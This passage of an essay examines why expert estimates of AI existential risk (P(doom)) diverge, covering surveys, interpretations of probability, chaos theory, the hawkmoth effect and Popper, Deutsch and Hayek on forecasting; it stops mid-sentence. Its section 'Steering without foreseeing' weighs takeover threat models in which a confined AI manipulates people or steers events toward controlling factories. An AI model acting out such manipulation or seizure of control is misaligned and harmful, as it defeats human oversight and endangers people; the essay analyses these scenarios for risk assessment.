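# Quantitative models and disagreement about catastrophic risk from complex systems

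## The question and the two positions

Many researchers have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. These estimates, often called P(doom), vary widely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who holds that the probability is effectively zero. People also disagree about whether anyone could work out the probability at all. Societies and technologies are complex systems, and some people conclude that a probability of catastrophe can only be a guess, while others build models and argue from the results.

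### What experts answer

Four recent surveys each asked experts for a figure about a different event. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026; Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises it in Hungarian. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on a standing panel of AI experts, whom it questions alongside superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts in tournaments). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's headline medians. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers the results. *Prioritization of Risks from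 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds.

| Survey | When | Event | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports it | December 2024 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of the people alive die within five years | 2100 | Median 5% (experts), 2.4% (superforecasters) |
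| Svenska Dagbladet, as Omni reports it | 2026 | AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some say nobody can estimate it |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | For each risk, an outcome such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

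The medians leave out most of the disagreement. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reports that in the December 2024 round the lower quartile was 1%, the upper quartile was 25%, and the highest answer was 100%. The question in the 2023 round, reprinted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026), asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to it ranged from 0% to 70%. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

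The four results do not all measure the same thing. If humanity permanently lost control of its future without a single death, AI Impacts would count it but the Forecasting Research Institute would not. If a war between autonomous weapons killed a billion people and then ended, only the Forecasting Research Institute would count it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic disasters, which reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential ones, after which humanity can never recover its full potential. The 272 experts used a far lower threshold than either, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion.

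Individual researchers' estimates cover different periods and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning the AI company Anthropic's systems with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the chance is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

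Someone with a high P(doom) may still worry more about other things. When researchers could name any concern, only 3% put existential risk first, as Responsible AI UK reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That result is compatible with a median P(doom) of 10%, since someone can take a one-in-ten risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

### The terms of the dispute

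A complex system has many interacting parts whose collective behaviour feeds back on the parts. In an economy, millions of purchases set prices, which then influence what people buy. Chaos is a separate property. A chaotic system is deterministic (the same starting state always leads to the same path), but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the paths have nothing in common. If an error doubles every day, one millimetre becomes more than a kilometre in twenty days.

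People often use "complex" and "chaotic" interchangeably, but a system can be one without the other. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic with only two moving parts. A city's food supply depends on thousands of firms that follow no common plan, yet the shops have bread most mornings.

A point forecast predicts a single value or event for a given time, such as snow in Oslo on 3 January. A probability forecast says how likely each possible outcome is, such as a 40% chance of snow and a 60% chance of none. If it doesn't snow, the point forecast was wrong, but the probability forecast could still be right, so it takes a longer record to fault a forecaster who gives probabilities.

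A model is a set of explicit assumptions together with rules for drawing consequences from them. It can be a computer simulation with hundreds of variables, or five steps on a sheet of paper with a probability beside each.

### Three readings of a probability

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Whether those remarks contradict each other depends on which of three common interpretations of probability is used.

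On one reading, a probability is an observed frequency. A commuter whose train was late on 30 of the last 100 mornings gives it a 30% chance of being late tomorrow. She needs a record of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class, and a reason to think tomorrow belongs in it.

A probability can also follow from a theory. Two fair dice total seven with a probability of one in six, because 6 of the 36 equally likely combinations add up to seven. This calculation doesn't require throwing the dice, but it relies on the assumption that they are fair.

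A probability can also express a degree of belief. If a man who has lost his keys is 80% sure that he left them at the office, the number measures his confidence, not how often the keys would be there over many identical evenings. In terms of bets, it means he would regard 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the keys are at the office. If he would also pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they are anywhere else, he would spend $1.20 to receive exactly $1, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Assigning 80% and 20% would be consistent, but 8% and 92% would be too, so consistency alone does not determine which pair he should hold.

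In practice, people combine these readings. A weather service, for example, runs a model based on physical theory many times from slightly different starting points, counts the runs that predict rain, and later checks its percentages against how often it rained.

There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no accepted theory from which to derive the probability of one. The survey answers are degrees of belief, and Portfolio rightly warns readers not to take them for measured frequencies. On this reading, Hinton can consistently hold a belief while knowing of no method that would produce it.

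Agreement would not change the status of such numbers. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human experts' answers. Kauk suggests that the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published expert polls. Human experts read the same polls, so agreement among them could have a similar cause.

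### The two positions

The sceptic about numbers argues that a probability deserves trust only when a record of similar cases or a tested theory supports it. Humanity has never built machines more capable than itself, so there is no record. There is no tested theory either, because the course of the technology depends on laboratories, governments and markets that react to one another and to forecasts. A convincing warning may lead to regulation that makes it false. Small events can also change the course of such a system, and the people in it keep changing its rules. A figure for 2100 therefore depends on the assumptions the modeller chose, and a model with twenty adjustable inputs can be made to produce 1% or 50%. Reporting this guess to one decimal place wrongly suggests that it was measured.

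The strongest form of this position rejects every estimate of the odds of catastrophe, including LeCun's zero and Yampolskiy's 99%. It offers no reassurance, because calling catastrophe "unlikely" is also a claim about the odds. People must then decide without odds, for instance by avoiding irreversible steps.

The surveys partly support the sceptic. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and the team that ran the survey is unsure what explains it. Answers to the extinction question were more consistent. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question in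 2023, and each version had a median of 5% or 10%. These results suggest that the wording had little effect on the answers, but they don't show that the respondents know anything about the risk.

Defenders of models argue that decisions already involve judgments about risk. A government that lets a company train a more powerful system acts as if the risk were tolerable, even if no official writes down a figure. Building a model makes that judgment explicit, so critics can challenge its assumptions one at a time. (The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged those who warn of catastrophe to produce such a model.) Defenders say a model can be useful without proving that a catastrophe will happen or predicting when. It can provide evidence that raises the estimated probability, just as wet pavement at dawn makes overnight rain more likely even though a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. It can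 also lower the estimate, for example by showing that the catastrophe requires several improbable things in a row.

The defender must also concede that a model whose inputs are degrees of belief can only output a degree of belief, that a model may omit the most important factor, and that a bad model should not change anyone's mind. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. They disagree about whether evidence weaker than a frequency or a tested theory can constrain a belief enough to make one number more reasonable than another.

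Both sides can draw on Field's survey of 111 AI experts. The answers fell into two clusters, with AI viewed as a controllable tool in one and an uncontrollable agent in the other. Experts in the first cluster also tended to think that they could simply switch off an AI that misbehaved. A modeller will welcome this finding because the belief about the off-switch is specific enough to examine. A sceptic will suspect that all these answers, including P(doom), express an outlook the experts already held. A correlation in a small sample, with a response rate of 10%, is not enough to show which interpretation is right.

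### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Much of the argument is confused because "unpredictable" can refer to at least four different claims. Only some of these can make a model worthless if true, so the two sides first need to establish which one the critic means.

He may mean that the exact path is unknowable. Nobody can predict which ball will drop out of a lottery machine next, because the balls collide chaotically, but anyone can compute the odds. If this is all that "unpredictable" means, a model can't predict the month in which humans will lose control of AI, but it could still estimate a 5% chance of that happening by 2100.

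The claim that the odds are unknowable is much stronger. Suppose the operator of the lottery machine adds and removes balls between draws, by a secret rule that he keeps changing. The record of past draws is then little help in predicting the next one, and no analysis can turn it into a probability. If the future of AI is like that, a model that ends in a single probability is fundamentally flawed, though it could still work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. The critic has to show that the rules do change in this way. Pointing out that society is complex, or that some systems are chaotic, does not show this.

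Some critics object that nobody can list all the possible outcomes. An insurer in 1900 who listed everything that could destroy a city would not have included the atomic bomb. Hinton, after naming engineered viruses and cyberattacks, said that there were "countless other ways" for AI to get rid of people. A model that adds up the risk from named routes leaves out the routes that nobody has thought of, which biases its total downward. It may also leave out safeguards that nobody has invented yet, which biases the total upward. The objection applies to estimates broken down by route, but not to the bare question of whether humanity survives to 2100, which has only two possible answers.

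The mildest claim is that the odds are knowable but nobody knows them yet. For example, nobody knows how often a new drug harms the liver before a trial, but running the trial would tell us. Some of the uncertainty about AI looks similar. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to suppose that progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. When the experts supposed rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median was 10%. Nobody knows today which scenario will happen, but it should be fairly clear by the end of 2030.

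## Working out what chaos rules out and what it leaves predictable

Chaos, which critics often cite when they call the future of AI unpredictable, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the exact state of a system. A short formula gives the approximate limit. This doesn't imply that the odds of different outcomes are unknowable. In one very simple chaotic system, anyone can work them out with a pocket calculator, though the same system also shows how a small mistake in a model can make those odds badly wrong.

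### How fast a small error grows

Until the nineteenth century, physicists assumed that knowing roughly how a system started was enough to predict roughly how it would end up, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*. This assumption had worked well for planets and comets. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed why it might not work for the weather. He used three equations to simulate a layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contained nothing random, yet the simulated fluid reversed its circulation at irregular intervals.

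One of the three variables rose to a peak on every circuit, and the height of each peak almost determined the height of the next. Lorenz idealised this relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The rule doubles M if M is below one half, and subtracts twice M from 2 if M is above one half. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, repeating forever. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432. The gap begins at 0.001 and doubles at every step, so after five steps it is 0.032.

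More generally, a small error in a chaotic system grows on average like e^(λt), where t is time and λ (lambda) is the error growth rate. Setting the grown error equal to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for t, gives the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast of the exact state is worthless:

predictability horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

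Here ln is the natural logarithm. For an error that doubles every step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

The standard example is the logistic map, x' = r·x·(1−x), which ecologists use as a crude model of a population that breeds once a season. Here x is the population as a share of the maximum its habitat can hold, x' is that share one season later, and r sets how fast the population breeds. A small population multiplies by almost r each season, while a population close to 1 crashes from overcrowding. The table tracks two populations at r = 4 whose starting values differ by one in a million.

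| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

A single step can multiply a small gap by anything from 0 to 4, but on average it doubles the gap. With an initial error of one in a million and a tolerated error of 1, the whole range of x, the formula gives a horizon of 19.9 steps. By step 20, one population has nearly filled its habitat and the other has nearly died out.

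Better measurement helps very little, because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. An ecologist who counted the fish or insects a thousand times more precisely could predict only ten more steps ahead.

### The odds that survive

Suppose there are a thousand such populations, all starting between 0.300000 and 0.300001. Forecasters call a collection like this an ensemble. After 30 steps the populations are scattered from 0 to 1, and nobody could say in advance where any one of them would be. But about 205 of them will be above 0.9, and a single population will also be above 0.9 about 20.5% of the time over a very long run.

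The figure comes from Lorenz's rule. If x is written as sin²(πM/2), the logistic map at r = 4 turns into exactly his rule for M. That rule stretches each half of the range to twice its length and lays one on top of the other, so points that start out evenly spread stay evenly spread. In the long run M therefore spends a tenth of its time in each tenth of the range. Since x is above 0.9 whenever M is above 0.795, the share of time is 1 − 0.795, or 20.5%. (A few starting points are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the map leaves where it is. A start chosen at random will almost certainly not be one of them.)

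So we can calculate the probability that x will exceed 0.9 at step 40 even if we can't predict whether it will, just as we can calculate the odds for a lottery machine.

### How a small change in the model removes a catastrophe

The same map also gives the critic some support. If any value of x above 0.98 counts as a catastrophe, the same calculation at r = 4 gives a long-run frequency of 9.0%, or about one catastrophe every eleven steps.

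The largest value the map can produce is r/4, which it reaches when x is one half. If r is lowered to 3.9, that maximum is 0.975, so x can never exceed 0.98 after the first step. Two modellers who agree about everything except whether r is 3.9 or 4 would therefore disagree about whether the catastrophe is routine or impossible. They might also struggle to settle the question from data, since the two versions never differ by more than 0.025 in a single step from the same x. If their measurements are off by that much, they won't be able to tell which version is right from a handful of observations.

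Less extreme statistics can also change abruptly. At r = 3.83 the chaos disappears, and almost every starting value ends up cycling through 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, so the share of time above 0.9 is exactly one third.

Chaos therefore allows forecasts of probabilities, but the probability of an extreme event can depend on a detail that hardly affects ordinary behaviour. For anyone who puts P(doom) at a few per cent, catastrophe is an extreme event of this sort. The example was chosen to make this point, with a threshold just above the ceiling at r = 3.9 and just below the ceiling at r = 4. If catastrophe had meant any value above 0.9, it would have been possible at both settings. People who model a real society don't know in advance whether their results are this sensitive, so they have to vary the inputs to find out.

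### Weather forecasts and climate projections

The atmosphere shows the same difference between predicting paths and predicting statistics. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that in the large atmospheric models of the time, a small error generally doubled every two to four days. More weather stations wouldn't remove the problem, because errors in eddies too small for a model to represent reach their full size within a fraction of a day and then disturb the larger pattern. After a day or so, the forecast is wrong by about one degree. If that error doubles every three days, it reaches eight degrees nine days later, or somewhat later in practice because growth slows as errors become large. Lorenz put the absolute limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

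Weather services respond to chaos with ensembles of model runs, which they use to calculate the percentages in their forecasts. The spread of the runs also indicates how far ahead a forecast can be trusted, since the runs diverge within three days in some weather patterns and stay close for more than a week in others. Far enough ahead, the ensemble shows only what is normal for the season.

Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, and Lorenz distinguished two sorts of prediction about it. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, such as that the next century will be colder than this one, while a scenario projection is a prediction of what would happen under some assumption, such as a doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration. Turning that projection into a forecast requires also predicting that the concentration will double, and whether it does depends on power stations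 and politics.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it. Several of the others were wrong mainly because the modellers had assumed too much or too little carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for that, 14 of the 17 matched. The corrected count is much closer to a test of the modellers' physics alone, because the first count also dep​ends on their guesses about human behaviour.

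The climate models' record is good for models of a chaotic system, and refutes the claim that chaos makes long-run modelling hopeless. It doesn't show that models of AI would do as well. Climate modellers were projecting a global average and could rely on well-tested physics, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate medians for slow and rapid AI progress resemble scenario projections, but they aren't based on any comparable theory.

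### When the model is slightly wrong

Ensembles account for errors in the starting values but assume that the equations are right. The most serious argument against model-based probabilities challenges that assumption. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents the argument as a story. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the world, and can therefore compute the future. The paper gives the demon two apprentices. The senior apprentice knows the true laws but can measure the starting state only roughly. The freshman has the same rough measurements and a model with a structural error, meaning that its equations have slightly the wrong form.

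The demon asks them to predict the number of fish in a pond. The freshman uses the logistic map at r = 4, with one step per week. The true law, which only the demon and the senior apprentice know, contains a small extra term:

x' = (1−ε)·4x(1−x) + ε·(16/5)·x(1−2x²+x³), with ε = 0.1

The two equations never disagree by more than 0.005 in one step. When x is 0.853, for example, the freshman's model gives 0.500 for the following week and the true value is 0.495. The freshman concludes that a model so close to the truth must also give nearly correct probabilities.

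Frigg and colleagues tested this by running an ensemble of 1,024 starting points forward under both equations. They divided the range of x into 32 equal bins and counted the points in each. After two and four weeks the two sets of counts overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped at all, so the freshman gave almost no probability to the bins where the fish population actually was. The senior apprentice's ensemble still gave sound odds. To check that they hadn't picked an unlucky start, Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starts. At eight weeks the freshman's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the original case.

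Even the four-week forecasts, which looked acceptable, lose money when the freshman opens a casino and uses them to set the odds for bets on the pond. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. They know no more than he does, and each bets a tenth of their money on every event whose stated probability falls in a certain band. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they brought. When the researchers gave the casino £1 million and reran the game from the 2,048 starts, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none survived beyond 40. The casino loses because it offers long odds on events that the model treats as nearly impossible, and some of those events are actually likely.

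Researchers call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state. Thompson and Smith summarize it in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*: a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the right ones without its answer being close to the right answer.

An obvious objection is that the trouble may be temporary. Frigg and colleagues report that by weeks 16 and 32 the two distributions looked alike again, because both had settled towards the long-run pattern. A modeller who only wants long-run frequencies might therefore ignore what happens in week eight. They answer that two similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into. The logistic map supports the first half of that answer. The freshman's equation and the demon's both reach a maximum of exactly 1, so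 neither rules out values above 0.98, but moving r from 4 to 3.9 changes the long-run frequency of such values from 9% to zero. (That is an error in a parameter rather than in the form of the equation, but the harm to the forecast is of the same kind.)

Frigg and colleagues accept that a model can show how something works and may reliably give bounds and broad features, but they object to precise long-range probabilities. Their main example is a set of official British climate projections that included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They also say their objection doesn't cast doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observation support.

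Their tentative remedy is to stop treating a model's output as a probability. For example, the freshman could refuse to quote any event at less than 20%. If his model gives 95% for one outcome and 5% for the other, he quotes 95% and 20%, which add up to more than 100% and so are not probabilities. Two of the nine gamblers still beat the casino when the floor was 5%, one did when it was 10%, and none did when it was 20%.

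This works for a casino, which is ruined by offering long odds on things that happen. It's much less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing different catastrophes, because a 20% floor would apply equally to an AI takeover and an invasion from space. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make decisions with such numbers. They also reject the more familiar approach of averaging over many models, arguing that nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how much weight each deserves. Setting aside some probability for model failure is a rougher version of that approach and faces a similar difficulty.

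### How common is the problem?

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have disputed the argument for years. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy from the pond to the models scientists use, and look for differences that weaken the analogy. One such difference is that the freshman wants to know which of 32 narrow bins the population will be in in a particular week, while much of climate science is about averages over regions and decades.

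Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg raise a related question in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They grant that a structural error seems in some cases to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos would, but ask how common such cases are. The single example of the pond can't show that. Frigg and Smith reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail, and restate their own claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits the probabilities the model can provide.

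A system is structurally stable, roughly speaking, if a small change to its equations changes its paths only a little. Mathematicians have shown that this is the normal case for smooth flows on compact two-dimensional surfaces, but such flows can't be chaotic. In higher dimensions there is no such guarantee. Frigg and colleagues infer that modellers should assume instability until they have reason to think otherwise. But they say they know of no rigorous proof that structural instability makes probabilities drift apart, only plausibility arguments. Even when a system is structurally unstable in the strict mathematical sense, a small change to its equations can barely move its averages. The term "hawkmoth effect" adds to the confusion because people use it somewhat loosely for the whole family of problems, as Lam (2021) observes in *Climate modelling and structural stability*.

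Winsberg's side is right that the pond example doesn't discredit models in general, and the temperature record is hard to reconcile with a sweeping version of the argument. But Frigg's side is right that anyone who publishes a probability from a nonlinear model should show that it stays about the same when the equations change slightly. Critics shouldn't have to prove that it doesn't. This standard is hard to meet for a model of AI risk, because reasonable modellers may disagree even about which variables to include.

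### Steering without foreseeing

Chaos also limits what an AI could foresee, which matters for models where a catastrophe depends on an AI carrying out a plan. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) begins with a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. No intelligence could plan that, because some step in the chain would depend on something chaotic. AI Impacts adds that few people worry about AI because of stories like this.

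It then compares three games by how far the best possible performance exceeds human ability. In tic-tac-toe there is no room for improvement, since most children learn to force a draw. In chess there is a lot of room, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball nobody can plan beyond the first few bounces, because the ball's motion is chaotic. If running a country or a company is more like pinball than chess, a superhuman AI might have less of an advantage than people expect.

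Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue for something like this. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows only that the advantage may be smaller than expected. It doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because humans do many things badly for reasons unrelated to chaos.

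Chaos may also limit how well an AI could predict people. AI Impacts reports that where the activity of neurons is chaotic, small differences typically grow large in less than a second. In that case, an AI could not manipulate someone by testing sentences on an exact running copy of their brain until one worked. It could still learn what usually persuades people, as advertisers do.

The most important reply is that an actor who can correct course needs much less long-range prediction. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably, so they don't need to work out where it will be after twelve bounces. AI Impacts similarly observes that people could control the weather only by adjusting their interventions every day as new uncertainties grew.

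The logistic map shows that controlling a chaotic system can take little foresight. At r = 4, x stays at 0.75 if it starts there, but a small departure doubles at every step. Someone who can measure x to within one millionth and nudge it slightly can wait until x comes within 0.001 of 0.75, which happens about once in 680 steps. One small push then moves x to 0.75, and pushes of a few millionths per step will hold it there indefinitely. The controller never needs to know where x would have been 20 steps later. The formula for the predictability horizon still applies, but it now gives the longest safe gap between corrections. If the controller can tolerate a departure of 0.001, one correction every ten steps is enough.

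A model of AI takeover has to assume that the AI can observe events, influence them, and react before small setbacks become large ones, but not that it can foresee events years ahead. These are still strong assumptions, but chaos theory doesn't rule them out. The same reasoning applies to the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator who can detect trouble early and stop it may not need a forecast for 2040, and a model that includes a resourceful AI but leaves out the human response will overstate the danger. However, neither side can rely on correction after an irreversible step, and chaos doesn't remove the advantage of reacting faster.

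### Which conditions a society developing AI meets

Long-run statistics help predict a chaotic system's future under two main conditions. The system must be stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, and it must not have several stable regimes, because the statistics would then depend on which one it ended up in. AI Impacts gives the same conditions for predicting human behaviour when the brain is chaotic.

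A society developing AI is plainly not stationary. The machines themselves change from year to year, and so do the laws, the companies and the habits of the people who use them. People also react to patterns. AI Impacts suggests that markets may be "anti-inductive", meaning that once traders notice a regularity they act on it and so destroy it. (Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge is a further objection, and doesn't depend on chaos at all.)

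But a changing system can still be modelled by someone who understands what is changing it. The climate is not stationary either, and climate modellers can project it because they know how its main driver, carbon dioxide, affects temperature. The equivalent for AI would be a tested relationship between the capabilities of AI systems and the harm they cause. Nobody has one that extends to machines more capable than people. Modellers can still assume such a relationship and work out what follows, provided they present the result as a scenario projection.

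The condition about rival regimes raises a more serious problem. Lorenz pointed out in 1975 that some physical systems have two or more possible climates, and chance may decide which one becomes permanent. Others stay in one regime for a very long time and then switch, as the Earth may do between ice ages and warmer periods. He noted that this persistence makes the near future easier to forecast but the long run harder to learn about, because even a lengthy record may come entirely from one regime. People have kept control of their machines for several decades, which makes it likely that they will still have control next month but is much weaker evidence about what would happen after a change of regime.

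An existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. In the logistic map, x repeatedly rises above 0.98 and comes back down, so the share of time it spends there is a meaningful quantity. Human extinction happens at most once. If its chance were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years, but over an infinite future the share of time spent extinct would be 100%, which doesn't help estimate the risk by 2100. A modeller instead has to imagine many possible histories starting from the present and estimate the fraction in which the catastrophe happens by a given date. Nobody can observe those histories, so the fraction depends on the model, unlike the share of rainy days in Oslo, which can be counted.

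Some parts of the problem come closer to meeting the conditions. The time it takes to build a power station, or the rate at which experienced engineers let mistakes through, usually changes slowly enough that the last five years are a reasonable guide to the next two. A modeller can estimate quantities like these from records and keep them separate from assumptions about regimes no one has yet seen. Lorenz also relied on slow change when he remarked that anyone could forecast, almost certainly correctly, that the next ice age would not arrive within a century.

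## Judging the claim that history and technology cannot be forecast

A single discovery can change a society within a few years. Several thinkers have concluded that nobody can forecast history or technology, for reasons that have little to do with the growth of small errors. Their arguments are strong objections to detailed forecasts of what people will invent or decide, but they don't rule out every long-range probability estimate. The few good studies of social forecasting show that it works on some questions and fails on others.

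### Future knowledge

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book directed against Marxism and other theories that claim to know where history is heading. In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

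The second premise is largely a point of logic. Anyone who could have written out the theory of relativity in 1850 would have discovered it then, so it would no longer have been a future discovery.

But this argument applies only to predicting what a discovery will contain. A newspaper editor can predict that thousands of readers will finish tomorrow's crossword without knowing any of the answers, and an investor can predict that next year's AI systems will be better than this year's without knowing how engineers will improve them. Popper accepted a similar limit, saying that his argument applied only to developments that new knowledge might influence and that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Lorenz's scenario projections are conditional predictions of this kind.

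Popper's argument also doesn't rule out estimating probabilities. A drug company can't know which of its hundred candidate molecules will work, but it can estimate from past trials roughly how many will. To conclude that nobody can put a probability on catastrophe, a follower of Popper would also have to assume that nobody can put odds on the discoveries that matter. This assumption is fairly plausible for AI. Whether humanity keeps control may depend on whether someone finds a reliable way to control machines more capable than people, and there is no record of similar searches from which to estimate the odds. Without one, it is as hard to justify being sure that someone will find a method as being sure that nobody will.

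The physicist David Deutsch takes the argument further in an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. If a magician had told her about it, she might have predicted that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that there would be no global warming. She would still have been wrong, because she couldn't have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

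Deutsch uses the word "prophecy" for forecasts that ignore new knowledge. He thinks a prediction is legitimate only if it follows from a good explanation, meaning one whose rivals have failed under criticism. In his view, no such explanation covers events that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. The fate of civilisation is one of these, so he concludes that giving it a probability is prophecy. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, from all causes, in the next hundred years. He makes an exception for the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because astronomers can calculate it.

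This exception makes Deutsch's distinction less sharp than it looks. He says that a forecast of Mars's orbit holds only if nobody decides to move Mars. The odds of an asteroid impact are also conditional on nobody deflecting the asteroid. An AI modeller could offer the same kind of figure, such as the risk if nobody finds a better method of control, though she lacks a theory as well tested as gravitation. Deutsch is right to ask for one, but that objection concerns the quality of her explanation, and it would apply to some models much more than others.

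He also argues that people should create knowledge faster, because each discovery makes them more resilient, and says that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. But if future knowledge is as unpredictable as he claims, it's hard to see how he can know that more of it will protect us on balance. He would presumably answer that this is a conjecture that has survived criticism so far, but a modeller who considers AI dangerous could defend that view in the same way.

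### Patterns, details and models of complex systems

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economists and biologists can predict patterns but not details. He reasoned that predicting a particular event in a complex system takes more facts than anyone can collect, but that people can still use a theory to work out what kinds of outcome the system can produce. Biologists can't use the theory of evolution to predict which species will be alive in a million years, but they can use it to rule out horses giving birth to foals with wings. Likewise, an economist can expect a low ceiling on rents to cause a shortage of flats without knowing which families won't find one.

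Hayek's argument is the easiest of these to accept, and it leaves modellers plenty to do. Its implications for P(doom) are less clear. "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100" resembles a pattern because it could happen in countless ways, but it can happen at most once, while Hayek's examples involve many species or many rented flats. His theories also mostly rule out outcomes, such as foals born with wings, rather than give them probabilities. A Hayekian might therefore be interested in a model showing that companies in a race tend to neglect safety, but still refuse to derive a probability of catastrophe from it.

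Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make a far more ambitious claim. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as a human, is impossible:

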